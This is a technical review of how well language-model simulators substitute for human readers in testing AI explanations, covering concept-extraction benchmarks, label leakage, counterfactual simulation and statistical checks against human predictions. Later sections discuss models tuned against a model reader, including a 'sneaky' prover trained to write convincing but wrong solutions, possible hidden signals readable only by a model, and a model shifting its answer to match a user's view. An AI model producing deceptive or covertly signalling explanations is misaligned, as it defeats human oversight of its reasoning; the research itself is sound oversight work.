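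The score is the share of the classifier's outputs that the simulator predicts correctly. The researchers chose the 40 texts so that the classifier was right on half of them. If the classifier were right on 90% of a typical sample, a simulator that classified every text correctly would score 90% on that sample without knowing anything about the classifier. On the balanced texts, it would score about 50%.

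Using GPT-4o mini let the researchers run about 24,560 experimental settings for roughly 7 dollars, less than half of what Chen and colleagues paid people to judge one explanation. Overall, three of the five concept-extraction methods gave better scores than no explanation, and two gave worse scores. Two Gemini models ranked the methods similarly.

When the simulator could see the class names, however, the researchers found no significant difference between prompts with and without explanations. They suspected that GPT-4o mini was solving the task directly, without using the concepts. Clear gains appeared only when they replaced the class names with labels, such as "Class_0" for "surgeon". They also acknowledged having no proof that people would rank the methods the same way.

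### A wider test with four simulators

Poché and colleagues repeated the experiment with six datasets: biographies, news stories, two sets of film reviews and two sets of short texts labelled by emotion. The biographies and one emotion dataset have 28 classes each, so the researchers used groups of three classes that the classifier often confused, such as dentist, physician and surgeon. The simulators were four open-weight models: Qwen3.5-9B, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 4 12B and Phi-4.

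They tested three kinds of explanation:

- concepts, as in *ConSim*
- attributions, which show how much each word contributed to a prediction
- rationales, which justify a prediction in ordinary language

A small language model, Qwen3.5-2B, wrote the rationales for the classifier's predictions. The results for rationales are therefore weak evidence of how useful a language model's explanations of its own answers are.

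When the class names were visible, explanations made little difference. For Qwen, Gemma and Phi-4, average scores were between 0.64 and 0.68 for every type of prompt. Concepts generally added one to three points, attributions made a significant difference only for Qwen, and rationales did not reliably help any of the three. Llama scored lower with every kind of explanation than without one. Poché and colleagues suggest that Llama may have been less capable.

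### Solving the task directly

The simplest prompt contained only a task description and the class names, with no examples, classifier predictions or explanation. The simulator still scored above 0.7 on several datasets with this prompt.

That score can't come from giving the right answers alone. Let $c$ be the share of the classifier's correct outputs that the simulator predicts, and $e$ the share of its errors that the simulator predicts. Half the test texts are of each kind, at least on average, so

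$$\text{score} = \tfrac{1}{2}c + \tfrac{1}{2}e$$

Since $c$ can't exceed 1, a score of 0.7 requires $e$ to be at least $2 \times 0.7 - 1 = 0.4$. The simulator must have predicted at least 40% of the classifier's errors, choosing the same wrong class as the classifier each time. If it predicted only 90% of the correct outputs, it must have predicted 50% of the errors.

One possible reason it could do this without any information about the classifier is that both read the texts in the same way and the official labels were hard to infer from them. For example, a biography with the official label "physician" might resemble a surgeon's. Both the classifier and the simulator would then choose "surgeon", and a person might well do the same. This seems likely for groups of classes that the researchers chose because the classifier confused them.

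The results were different on IMDB, one of the film review datasets. Without examples, every simulator identified the labelled sentiment of more than 90% of the reviews. But the classifier had got half of them wrong, so the simulators matched its outputs only 45% to 53% of the time. Adding examples and explanations did not solve the problem. The task prior led to a poor score only because the researchers had balanced the test, and on a typical sample of reviews the same behaviour would have looked like excellent simulation.

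### Did the explanations change anything?

Poché and colleagues also compared the simulators' predictions under different prompts. Average agreement between any two prompts was between 77% and 90%, so adding an explanation changed at least one prediction in ten. The simulators were therefore not simply ignoring the explanations. Average scores changed much less, so most of the changes must have cancelled out or replaced one wrong prediction with another. Poché and colleagues hypothesize that the task prior mostly determines the predictions and that explanations have a smaller effect.

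One piece of evidence that a model simulator can score well without using the explanation comes from two very different explanations of the class "dentist". One extraction method produced a concept described by "D.D.S.", "Dentistry" and "teeth", which counted in favour of the class. Another produced a concept described by "Scholarship", "Ph.D." and "Professor", which counted against it. Both methods had an average score of 0.712 on the group containing dentists, physicians and surgeons.

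The first description may not be more useful for this test, even though it looks much better. Anyone who knows what a dentist is would expect "teeth" to count in favour of the class. To predict the classifier's errors, a reader needs to know where it departs from common sense, and the description about scholarship could be more informative about that. The equal scores could mean that simulators rely on their task priors, or that neither explanation contained much useful information.

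Explanations helped most clearly on groups of emotions that are easy to confuse, such as anger, annoyance and neutral. Without explanations, simulators scored lower on these groups, so they had more room to improve. Poché and colleagues infer that explanations matter more when a simulator can't easily solve the task itself.

The wording of the prompt might also have encouraged the simulators to solve the task themselves. The *ConSim* prompt begins "You are a classifier". The standard prompt in the replication asked the simulator to assign a class to each text and presented the classifier's predictions simply as labels, so a simulator that sorted the texts by its own judgement was arguably following instructions.

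Poché and colleagues therefore tried a prompt that told Qwen more clearly to reproduce another classifier's output, even where Qwen would disagree. This generally lowered Qwen's score. Perhaps Qwen departed from its own judgement more often but couldn't tell where the classifier's output differed from it.

### Hiding the class names creates another shortcut

When the class names are hidden, a simulator can't answer "surgeon" even if it recognises a surgeon's biography. It has to work out whether surgeons are Class_0, Class_1 or Class_2 using only the explanations and examples. But an explanation can reveal which class is which without revealing anything about how the classifier makes decisions.

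Poché and colleagues demonstrated this with a deliberately empty explanation they called *classes-as-concepts*. Each concept is the name of a class, so the explanation for Class_0 is "surgeon". When the class names are visible, this is like saying that the classifier predicted "surgeon" because of "surgeon", and it changed the average score by only 0.002 with Qwen as the simulator. When the names were hidden, it raised the score by 0.138 over no explanation and beat every real method.

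The best real method, a sparse autoencoder (a small neural network that learns the concepts), was only 0.022 behind, so its gain over no explanation was about 0.116 with hidden names. With visible names, no two methods differed by more than about 0.02. Much of the larger gain probably came from identifying the classes, since a simulator given "D.D.S." and "teeth" next to Class_0 can easily infer that Class_0 means dentists. The comparison also exaggerates the benefit of explanations because, in a third of the cases, the simulator without an explanation had no examples either and could only guess which class was which.

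*ConSim* originally ranked the methods by combining results with visible and hidden class names. The methods differed mainly when the names were hidden, so the ranking may largely reflect how well each method's words identify the classes. That isn't the whole explanation, because the sparse autoencoder also came first in the replication when the names were visible, though it led the other real methods by less than two points.

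Hiding the names inside the explanations as well would not fully solve the problem. The phrase "performs operations in a hospital" identifies surgeons almost as well as the word "surgeon", and an explanation without any such clues might also be useless for legitimate purposes.

### Adjusting the score for label leakage

Classes-as-concepts is an extreme case of *label leakage*, in which an explanation reveals the answer but not the reasons for it. In 2020, Hase and colleagues tried to correct for leakage in a test where the simulator saw an explanation of the output it had to predict. An explanation that ended with "so the answer is B" would make the prediction trivial.

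Their solution was to check whether the simulator could predict the output from the explanation alone, without the question. If it could, they treated the explanation as leaking. For each item $i$, let $a_i$ be 1 if the simulator is right with both the question and the explanation, and 0 otherwise. Let $b_i$ be the same for the question alone. *Leakage-adjusted simulatability* (LAS) is the average of the gains on leaking and non-leaking items:

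$$\text{LAS} = \frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{1}{n_L}\sum_{i \in L}(a_i - b_i) + \frac{1}{n_N}\sum_{i \in N}(a_i - b_i)\right]$$

Here $L$ is the set of leaking items, $N$ is the set of non-leaking items, and $n_L$ and $n_N$ are their sizes.

Suppose 80 of 100 explanations leak, and without explanations the simulator is right on 60% of each group. With explanations, its accuracy rises to 95% on the leaking items but falls to 55% on the others. The raw gain is 27 points because most of the items leak. LAS gives the two groups equal weight, so it is $(35 - 5)/2 = 15$ points. Leakage still contributes to the score, but a method cannot raise its score just by leaking more often. Hase and colleagues also trained models to write explanations that helped the simulator, with a penalty for leakage, and found that this training could raise LAS.

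This adjustment can't be applied directly to *ConSim*, where the test texts have no explanations. Classes-as-concepts helps with every text by revealing what the hidden labels mean, rather than giving away the output for any particular text. Comparing real methods with classes-as-concepts is a more suitable check, because a method that scores no higher hasn't been shown to convey anything beyond the meaning of the labels.

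Leakage is less of a problem when the simulator predicts the answer to a different question, as in the tests by Chen and colleagues. The explanation may state the original answer, but the simulator also sees that answer in the no-explanation baseline. Repeating it adds no information, although it could still influence the prediction.

### Would people take the same shortcuts?

Neither *ConSim* nor the replication used human readers. The replication also used only simulators with up to 15 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and did not let them reason before answering. Poché and colleagues caution that their findings might not apply to larger or better models. A larger model might be better at setting aside its own view of a text, but it would also have learned more about the task. The tasks were familiar ones that were probably in the simulators' training data, which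 makes it especially easy to score well without using the explanation.

People can also solve some tasks without the explanation. Most people can tell whether a film review is positive, and would infer from the words "D.D.S." and "teeth" that someone is a dentist. A model that solves the task directly is therefore not necessarily a bad substitute for a person, but it is a bad one when it has learned answers that the person doesn't know. For example, a model may have memorised the depth of an ocean trench and predict correctly without the explanation, while a person without a search engine would have to rely on it.

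Even on familiar tasks, people may rely less on their own judgement than the simulators did. The film-review experiment by Pruthi and colleagues was balanced in the same way as *ConSim*. Its crowdworkers, who had seen examples of the classifier's outputs, averaged 68% to 75%, while the language models in the replication scored 45% to 53% on IMDB.

The workers may have learned something about the classifier from the examples, or they may have misread the same reviews that it misclassified. The two studies also used different classifiers and numbers of examples, so the comparison is only weak evidence that people and models behave differently. Researchers would have to give people and models the same reviews to find out.

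### Gains when the right answer is a poor guide

Mayne and colleagues found gains from the explanations of all 18 models they tested, in conditions where knowing the right answer was much less useful. The replication therefore does not show that language models can't use explanations.

The study used 1,000 pairs of questions from each of seven datasets. In one dataset, the explained model reads a patient's age, symptoms and test results, and predicts whether the patient has heart disease. In six of the datasets, the second question in each pair, the counterfactual, is another real record that differs from the first in at most two features. The seventh, Moral Machines, contains dilemmas about self-driving cars and has no right answers. The simulator reads an explanation of the model's answer to one question and predicts its answer to the other. This is easier than forming a general picture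 of a classifier from 20 examples, which may be one reason the gains were larger than in the replication.

The explained models were often wrong. Qwen3-32B averaged 55% accuracy on the six datasets with right answers, so a simulator that always gave the right answer would have matched it about 55% of the time. The simulators matched Qwen3-32B on 71% of all counterfactuals when they had no explanation and 81% when they had one. They must have used something other than the right answers, such as Qwen3-32B's original answer or their own expectations of how a language model would respond.

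A model's original answer can help a simulator predict its answer to a new question. In a separate test with the Qwen 3 family, the researchers removed the original answer from the baseline, so that the simulator saw only the new question. Qwen3-0.6B then showed the largest gain, although its explanations had been the least useful in the main test. It almost always chose the same class, so seeing one of its answers helped a great deal in predicting the next. If the baseline omits the original answer, the gain attributed to the explanation includes what the simulator could have learned from the answer alone.

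Some results also show that the explanations influenced the simulators' predictions. On Moral Machines, explanations by Gemma 3 12B made the predictions significantly worse, with a normalised gain of −30%, which would be very unlikely if the simulators had ignored them. In one case from this dataset, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it preferred not to intervene. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. All five simulators had predicted that it would not, and a person who took the explanation seriously would probably have made the same mistake.

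However, most of the gain came from information that another model could also provide, such as a plausible reason for the answer. Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a different family of models that had given the same answer. The simulators still obtained between 88% and 95% of the normalised gain, depending on the family of the explained model. The researchers emphasise the remaining difference, which was consistent and suggests that models have information about themselves that other models lack.

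### How much the gain depends on the simulator

The five simulators differed considerably, as the table shows. A *false change* occurs when a simulator predicts that the explained model will change its answer, but the model repeats it.

| Simulator | Accuracy without → with explanation | Raw gain (points) | Normalised gain | False changes without → with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 65.0% → 76.9% | 11.9 | 34% | 38.8% → 20.4% |
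| gpt-oss-20b | 66.9% → 77.8% | 10.9 | 33% | 35.4% → 18.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 68.2% → 79.5% | 11.3 | 36% | 29.9% → 14.5% |
| GPT-5 mini | 77.9% → 83.2% | 5.2 | 24% | 21.0% → 13.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79.4% → 84.2% | 4.8 | 23% | 17.2% → 11.8% |

The two strongest simulators gained less than half as many points as the others. Mayne and colleagues attribute this to the stronger simulators' higher baselines, but those simulators' normalised gains were also smaller, so a lack of room to improve isn't the only reason. They may have already worked out some of what the explanations contained, or their remaining errors may have been harder to correct.

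The figures for GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash come from about 19,700 predictions each, versus 122,200 for each other simulator, and apparently cover only the three GPT-5 models. The narrower coverage doesn't account for the difference, because the published averages imply that the other simulators gained about 13 points when predicting those three models. The simulators agreed more on which models' explanations were most useful, with a rank agreement of 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1.

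All five simulators were language models, so the study does not establish how much explanations would help people. Without an explanation, the simulators often wrongly expected a small difference between two records to change the explained model's answer, and explanations corrected some of these errors. In Hong and Roth's first study, people's accuracy suggested that they instead tended to expect the model to repeat its answer. If people rarely made the simulators' error on these records even without an explanation, they would gain less from having it corrected than the language models did.

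## Which cues can a model reader use that a human reader cannot?

A model simulator may answer questions in much the same way as the explained model, know facts that the intended reader doesn't, or learn more than a person would from the same text. Any of these can improve its predictions without making the explanation more useful to people. Researchers have shown that some of these differences exist, but there is little direct evidence of how much they distort simulation scores.

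### Resemblance to the explained model

If the simulator and the explained model are the same model, the simulator can use its own answer to the counterfactual as its prediction. In the Casablanca example, the explanation leads a person to predict "yes" to the pork belly question, but GPT-4 answers "no". GPT-4 as the simulator could ignore the explanation and correctly predict "no", so a misleading explanation would count as a good one. A related model might do the same, because models from one family often have similar training.

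A simulator that predicts the explained model's answers by solving the task itself does well only where that model is right or makes mistakes that any reader might make. A simulator closely related to the explained model can also predict mistakes peculiar to that model. Each correct prediction of this kind raises simulation precision, which is measured without a baseline. Explanation gain, however, may fall, because the similarity also makes the simulator more accurate without the explanation, which leaves less room for improvement.

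*Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026) describes an earlier experiment by Binder and colleagues in which a model predicted its own output more accurately than another model could. To find out whether such an advantage affects simulation scores, researchers would need related and unrelated simulators to predict the outputs of the same explained models. A simulator that is better at prediction in general should do better on all of them, whereas resemblance should help it only with models related to it.

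Chen and colleagues' results allow a rough check, although they did not run this comparison themselves. If GPT-4 had a large advantage in predicting itself, its explanations should have outscored GPT-3.5's by much more on SHP, where GPT-4 was the simulator, than on StrategyQA, where people were. The table averages the two kinds of explanation for each model.

| Task | Simulator | Precision, GPT-3.5's explanations | Precision, GPT-4's explanations | Difference in points | Reduction in wrong predictions |
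|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA | People | 77.1% | 82.5% | 5.5 | 24% |
| SHP | GPT-4 | 85.8% | 92.3% | 6.5 | 46% |

If people would also have found a difference of 5.5 points on SHP, the same-model bonus would be only one point. The comparison looks less reassuring when measured by errors, because GPT-4's explanations reduced wrong predictions by about a quarter on StrategyQA and almost half on SHP. If people would have found a reduction of a quarter on SHP too, the bonus would be about three points. Both estimates assume that a human result on one task carries over to another, so they can't show that a bonus exists or rule out a larger one. GPT-4 may also resemble GPT-3.5, another OpenAI model, which would hide part of any family bonus.

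Mayne and colleagues had better data for this question because their simulators included models related to four of the five explained families. They inspected a chart of normalised gains for bias towards related models. Gemma 3 27B appeared to favour explanations by Gemma models, but the two OpenAI simulators showed no bias towards GPT-5 models, and Gemini 3 Flash gave the Gemini 3 models relatively low scores. Mayne and colleagues describe any bias as marginal. The ranking of explained models also hardly changed when they left out one simulator at a time (the rank agreement was 0.95), so no single simulator's preferences can have influenced it much.

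They still excluded models from the same family from their test with substitute explanations, where models' own explanations had an advantage of only 1.7 to 4.3 points of normalised gain. Even a small benefit from belonging to the same family could have produced an advantage of that size.

Mayne and colleagues' accuracy figures provide another check, because Qwen3-32B and Gemma 3 27B each served as both a simulator and an explained model. Mayne and colleagues also estimated how consistently these two models answer. Those estimates imply that a second copy of Qwen3-32B, answering the counterfactuals for itself, would match the first on at least 88% of them, and that a second copy of Gemma 3 27B would match on at least 95%. When the two models acted as simulators without seeing explanations, their accuracy averaged only 65% and 68% across all explained models.

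If either simulator had been as accurate as its copy when predicting itself, the average baseline for that explained model would have risen by more than four points. But the baselines for Qwen3-32B (71.2%) and Gemma 3 27B (71.0%) were slightly lower than those for the three Claude models (72.0% to 74.0%), which were not related to any of the simulators. So these simulators probably did not just give their own answers as predictions, even where that would have worked very well. They could still have gained a smaller advantage from predicting themselves.

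Hase and Potts tried to block the cue by repeatedly generating counterfactuals to find ones on which the simulator's own answer differed from the explained model's. A simulator that reported its own answer to one of these two-option questions would be wrong. Finding such questions was much harder on MMLU, a set of exam questions, although the simulator (Qwen3-235B) and the explained model (OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b) came from different developers. Even unrelated models can give the same answer when both know the right one.

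This filter selects questions on which the explained model's answers are unexpected for one particular simulator, but those answers might not surprise people. A person who agreed with the explained model could do well on the filtered questions by giving their own answers. The filter therefore makes the test fairer for that simulator but doesn't make its score comparable with a human's.

### Knowledge that the intended reader lacks

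An explanation can leave out a fact that a model simulator knows and a person doesn't. In an example that Mayne and colleagues take from Chen and colleagues, the explained model reasons that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because a hummingbird weighs 2 grams and a pea 1 gram. The counterfactual question is whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill, and the explanation doesn't give the weight of a dollar bill.

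The explanation provides a method, comparing two weights, but gives only one of them. A dollar bill weighs about 1 gram, but most people probably don't know that. Without a search engine, they would have to abstain or guess. A language model is more likely to know the figure, and if it does, it can fill the gap and predict "yes". If the explained model also answers "yes", the incomplete explanation counts as sufficient.

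A model's knowledge of obscure facts can change both an explanation's precision and the number of questions it seems to cover. Suppose an explanation is tested on ten counterfactual questions, four of which depend on obscure facts. A person attempts the other six and gets four right, so precision is 67%. A model simulator gives the same six answers and also gets the four obscure questions right, so precision is 80% and the explanation seems to cover all ten questions.

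A no-explanation baseline removes only part of this effect. A simulator that has learned both weights can predict "yes" to the original dollar bill question without the explanation, so it shows no gain. But if the explanation had wrongly given the pea's weight as half a gram, the simulator would predict "yes" without the explanation and "no" with it. If the explained model answered "no", the explanation would have improved the simulator's prediction, but only because the simulator had learned the weight of a dollar bill. The same explanation would not help a person who didn't know that weight.

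Comparing the model with people may not reveal that the model is supplying missing facts itself, if those people can look the facts up. Chen and colleagues' annotators could use a search engine, so GPT-4's agreement with them doesn't show that it predicts like a user who only reads the explanation. A better test would add the missing fact to the question for half of the readers, both human and model. If this helped people much more than the model, the model had probably been supplying the fact already.

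Mayne and colleagues criticise counterfactuals like the dollar bill question because they mainly test whether the explained model's knowledge is consistent with the reader's. In Mayne and colleagues' own questions, the record contains most of the necessary information, but specialist knowledge can still help. One heart disease record mentions a "flat ST segment" (the ST segment is part of the electrical trace of a heartbeat). If the counterfactual had a different ST segment and the explanation didn't discuss it, a reader would need to know whether the change was worrying. Most patients wouldn't know this but a cardiologist would, and a language model might well predict more like the cardiologist.

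Knowledge of obscure facts could plausibly inflate a model reader's scores, but nobody seems to have measured by how much. GPT-4's better predictions in ALMANACS are weak evidence of this effect, because such knowledge would rarely have helped with those questions.

### Text that is more useful to models than to people

Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, found that the reasoning text people liked least was often the best training material for models. They trained four small Llama and Qwen models to answer questions about which events happened at the same time. Each version learned from correct answers accompanied by one of four kinds of text:

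- the long reasoning that DeepSeek R1 wrote before answering
- a summary of that reasoning by GPT-4o mini
- an explanation that GPT-4o mini wrote from the reasoning and the answer
- a short, verifiably correct derivation produced by an algorithm

Training on DeepSeek R1's reasoning gave three of the four models their highest accuracy. The researchers also asked 100 people to rate the texts, 25 for each kind. On a scale from 1 to 5, participants rated how easily they could follow each step at 3.46 for the R1 reasoning and 4.84 for the algorithm's derivations. They rated mental demand at 4.65 for the R1 reasoning and 2.31 for the derivations. Yet the derivations, which people found clearest, were among the least effective training material.

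This is good evidence that models can benefit from text that people find confusing, but it doesn't show that they do so in a simulation test. The models learned from thousands of examples during training, whereas a prompted simulator reads one explanation and makes a prediction. The participants also only rated the texts. Ratings are a poor guide to simulation precision, so the participants might have predicted better from the R1 reasoning than their ratings suggest.

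Text that is easy to read can be uninformative. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) estimates how much each reasoning step affected a model's answer and tests whether the text reveals which steps mattered. The text revealed this reasonably well for incorrect responses but hardly at all for correct ones. A person could follow every step of a correct response and still not know which steps to rely on when predicting the next answer.

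Some researchers measure readability with another model. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) tests whether a weaker model can successfully continue a partial reasoning text, and also measures length, repetition and backtracking. A weaker model may have some of the same difficulties as a person, but it could also use patterns that a person would miss. The continuation test can't distinguish these possibilities without human readers.

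An explanation that helps one model simulator can hurt another. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) compares explanations that two Qwen models gave before and after training, using five simulators, from Gemma 3 12B to the much stronger Claude Opus 4.8. The simulators saw a transcript of the explained model's behaviour, with or without its explanation. The explanations from before training did not improve the simulators' predictions. The explanations from after training made the weak simulators more accurate and the strong ones less accurate.

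The paper attributes the harm to confident, specific claims that were often wrong. Strong simulators may also have started with more correct predictions that the explanations could change to wrong ones. Since all the readers were models, it is unclear whether the explanations would have helped or misled people. A study with only one simulator could have found either that the explanations helped or that they misled, depending on the simulator.

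### Training explanations against a model simulator

Chen and colleagues suggest using a model simulator's scores as a training signal. This relies on GPT-4's agreement with people, which they measured on ordinary explanations. Training would favour explanations with unusually high scores, which the simulator is more likely to be able to use better than people can.

A simple model shows the size of the problem. Let $H$ be the score that an explanation would receive with human simulators, and $D$ the difference between the model simulator's score and that human score. Training rewards their sum, $S = H + D$. If $H$ and $D$ vary independently across explanations and are normally distributed, then choosing explanations with a higher $S$ improves the human score by only a fraction of the increase:

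$$\frac{\Delta H}{\Delta S} = \frac{\sigma_H^2}{\sigma_H^2 + \sigma_D^2}$$

Here $\sigma_H$ and $\sigma_D$ are the standard deviations of $H$ and $D$. If both are 10 points, a 12-point increase with the model simulator corresponds to only a 6-point increase with people. This applies only to selecting among existing explanations. Training can also produce new kinds of text, and the earlier agreement figures may no longer hold for them.

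If the simulator already knows the weight of a dollar bill, training would give an explanation that omits it the same reward as one that includes it, even though a human reader may not know the weight. If the training also favoured short explanations, it would encourage the omission. In principle, training could even favour wording that signals an answer to the simulator without people noticing.

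Hase and Potts applied a version of this training to the reasoning that models write before answering. In one setting, they added a misleading cue to a question, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favours a particular answer. The counterfactual was the same question without the cue. Training rewarded reasoning that let a model simulator correctly predict the model's answer to the counterfactual, so the reasoning had to show whether the cue had affected the original answer.

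On questions about whether one sentence follows from another, the simulator detected 87% of cue-influenced answers after the training, up from 12%, with false alarms below 3%. In one example from another dataset, the trained model discusses why eating a husband's last doughnut was inconsiderate and then writes, "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective." A person could use that admission as easily as a model could.

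The gains were much smaller on the more varied counterfactuals written by a model. The advantage from reading the reasoning rose from 1.5 to 2.4 points on one dataset and from 1.5 to 3 points on another. On two others, simulators became more accurate because the explained model's answers became easier to predict, and reading the reasoning helped them no more than before. So a higher score after training doesn't necessarily mean a better explanation, even for the model simulator.

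The training method also affected the length of the reasoning. When Hase and Potts relied on reinforcement learning alone, which rewards successful attempts, the average grew from 137 to 187 words. When a model rewrote unhelpful reasoning, the length hardly changed. Extra words may take more effort for a person to process than for a model simulator, but the main experiments did not include human readers.

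Related research on checking solutions did test people. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a large model, the prover, to solve school maths problems in a way that a much smaller model, the verifier, could check. The prover alternated between a helpful role, in which it earned rewards for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and a "sneaky" role, in which it earned them for convincing but incorrect solutions. The verifier learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones.

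Human contractors then had 45 seconds to judge each solution. When the researchers trained a prover only to get the right answer, people became slower and less accurate at checking its work. When they trained a prover with the small verifier, people became faster and more accurate over successive rounds of training. By the end, the solutions were about as easy to check as the original model's, and more of them were correct, though not as many as with training for correctness alone.

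These results show that training against a model reader can help people, but the benefit depends on how the training is set up. When the verifier was as large as the prover, performance was strong but the solutions were hard to read, although Kirchner and colleagues could not rule out badly chosen training settings as the cause. When they rewarded the prover for convincing the verifier whether or not the solution was correct, they found no significant change in how accurately people judged its solutions. This last finding is weak evidence because it came from a pilot with design flaws.

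Chen and colleagues' proposal has a safeguard that this last version lacked, because it rewards an explanation only if it leads to correct predictions, however convincing it is. But the safeguard doesn't ensure that a person could make the same predictions. Judging a solution is also a different task from predicting another answer, so a small verifier that works well for one might not work for the other.

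*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) trains a separate model to translate finished solutions into a form that is easier to check, to try to avoid the loss of accuracy. It reports that this improves readability without harming accuracy, but it judges readability only qualitatively and leaves human evaluation to future work.

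## How should a study check its model simulators against people?

A study can check its model simulator by comparing the model's predictions with people's predictions on the same items. The items must be a random sample of those the model will score, and the people must resemble the explanations' intended readers. The check doesn't require thousands of human predictions.

### Collecting comparable predictions

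The weaknesses of earlier comparisons suggest the following procedure.

1. Recruit the intended readers. An explanation of a heart disease diagnosis could be for patients or for cardiologists, who know different things. Allow a search engine only if those readers would normally use one.
2. Draw items at random from the full set, ideally with one counterfactual per explanation, since counterfactuals that share an explanation aren't independent.
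3. Give people and the model the same material, instructions and worked examples.
4. Ask both whether the explanation allows a prediction, then ask for a best guess either way. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, only the models could abstain, which exaggerated their gains relative to people's. With both answers, researchers can calculate scores with and without abstentions.
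5. Collect predictions with and without the explanation, and assign people at random so that nobody sees an item twice.
6. Report agreement, accuracy and explanation gain for both kinds of simulator, and how often each abstained. Have at least three people read each item, so that there is a human–human figure for comparison.

### The alternative annotator test

Agreement figures don't come with a pass mark. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed a test that provides one. It asks whether a model represents a group of annotators about as well as a member of the group does. With three human simulators, it would work like this:

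1. Set one person aside and treat the other two as the reference group.
2. For each item, calculate the share of the reference group that made the same prediction as the model, and the share that made the same prediction as the person set aside.
3. Calculate $\rho^f$, the share of items on which the model matches the group at least as well as the person does, and $\rho^h$, the share on which the person matches it at least as well as the model does. Ties count towards both.
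4. Use a paired t-test to check whether $\rho^f > \rho^h - \varepsilon$. The margin $\varepsilon$ lets the model do slightly worse than the person because it is cheaper.
5. Repeat this for the other two people, with a stricter significance threshold to allow for multiple tests.
6. Pass the model if it wins against at least half of the people, which here means two of the three.

Calderon and colleagues recommend a margin of 0.1 for crowdworkers, 0.15 for trained annotators such as students, and 0.2 for experts, who are the most expensive to hire. Researchers should fix the margin before they see any predictions, because it can decide the result. In the experiments by Calderon and colleagues, almost every model failed with margins below 0.05 and almost every model passed with margins above 0.3. They suggest using 50 to 100 items, although a margin of 0.1 typically required 100 to 150.

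At least one model passed the test on nine of the ten datasets, but none of these involved predicting another model's answers. Results also varied within a single dataset of skin lesion images, where models passed on questions about colour but did poorly on questions about shape. A simulator might pass on one type of counterfactual and fail on another, so each type needs its own test.

The test compares the model with one person at a time, so each person has to read at least 30 items. This is difficult in crowdsourced studies, where many people may each read only a few. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) adapts the test for such studies. It repeatedly draws a random set of items with three human answers each, replaces one answer per item with the model's, and measures how agreement changes. By default, the model passes if this version can rule out an increase in disagreement of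 more than 10%.

About 100 items were often enough. Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets, and with the default prompt, models passed in 35% of the combinations. The researchers recommend using the test only when chance-corrected agreement between people is at least 0.2, because a model answering at random could pass when agreement was below 0.1. Chen and colleagues' annotators on SHP had a kappa of 0.265, just above this minimum.

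### What a pass allows

Passing the check justifies using the model in place of another reader from the same group, on the same kind of item, but the model's precision may still differ from people's.

The earlier invented example shows how large the difference can be. Each person makes random errors on 15% of items, and the model differs from the careful reading only on the 8% of items where the explanation misleads people. In a test with three people, $\rho^f$ would be about 5 points higher than $\rho^h$, so the model would very probably pass with 100 items and a margin of 0.1, even though its precision would be 100% and people's would be 79%.

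The model passes because the test treats people's mistakes as noise around a shared answer. That makes sense for labelling restaurant reviews, where researchers want the label most people would choose. In a simulation test, however, researchers also want to measure people's mistakes.

Omar and colleagues also offer a stricter version, which a model fails if it raises agreement too much or lowers it too much. The invented model would fail this version. But if it departed from the careful reading on 12% of items instead of 8%, it would raise agreement by less and could pass with enough items. Its precision would still be 100%, compared with 77% for people, so researchers need to compare accuracy separately whichever version they use.

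Calderon and colleagues warn that a researcher could make a model look good by comparing it with careless annotators. They ask researchers to describe their annotators and report how well the annotators agreed with one another.

### Correcting the model's score with human readings

If researchers know how far a model's score differs from people's on a sample, they can correct its score on a larger set. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, provide a general method for this. Suppose the model alone reads $N$ items, and both the model and a person read another $n$. Let $m$ be 1 if the model simulator predicts the explained model's answer correctly and 0 otherwise, and let $h$ be the same for the person. The corrected estimate of human precision is

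$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} m_j \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(m_i - h_i)$$

The first term is the model's score on the large set, and the second is its average overestimate on the shared items. Suppose the model scores 0.90 on a large set of 2,000 items. On 200 shared items, it scores 0.88 and people score 0.80. The corrected estimate is then $0.90 - (0.88 - 0.80) = 0.82$.

The 95% confidence interval extends on either side of the estimate by

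$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{s^2_{m-h}}{n} + \frac{s^2_m}{N}}$$

where $s^2_{m-h}$ is the variance of the differences on the shared items and $s^2_m$ is the variance of the model's scores. If the model and the person score differently on 20% of the shared items, $s^2_{m-h}$ is $0.20 - 0.08^2$, or about 0.194. The interval is then 0.82 ± 0.06.

The 200 human readings alone would have given 0.80 ± 0.055, a slightly narrower interval than the corrected one (± 0.062 before rounding), so adding the 2,000 model readings made the estimate less precise. We can rewrite the corrected estimate as $0.80 + (0.90 - 0.88)$, which is the human score plus an adjustment for the 200 shared items being slightly harder than average, based on the model's scores. This adjustment adds more noise than it removes unless the items that are hard for people also tend to be hard for the model.

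*PPI++* (2023) solves this problem by giving the adjustment a weight, $\lambda$. In the form used by *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026), the estimate is equivalent to

$$\hat{p}_\lambda = \bar{h}_n + \lambda\,(\bar{m}_N - \bar{m}_n)$$

where the bars are averages over the items in each set. A weight of 1 gives the original correction, and a weight of 0 ignores the model. The estimate is unbiased for any fixed weight, even if the model is biased, and with a well-chosen weight it is at least as precise as the human readings alone. The table shows the interval for the illustration and for a version in which the model and people score differently on only 10% of items.

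| Method | Scores differ on 20% of items | Scores differ on 10% of items |
|---|---|---|
| Human readings alone | ±0.055 | ±0.055 |
| Full correction ($\lambda = 1$) | ±0.062 | ±0.044 |
| Best weight ($\lambda$ about 0.3 and 0.75) | ±0.053 | ±0.043 |

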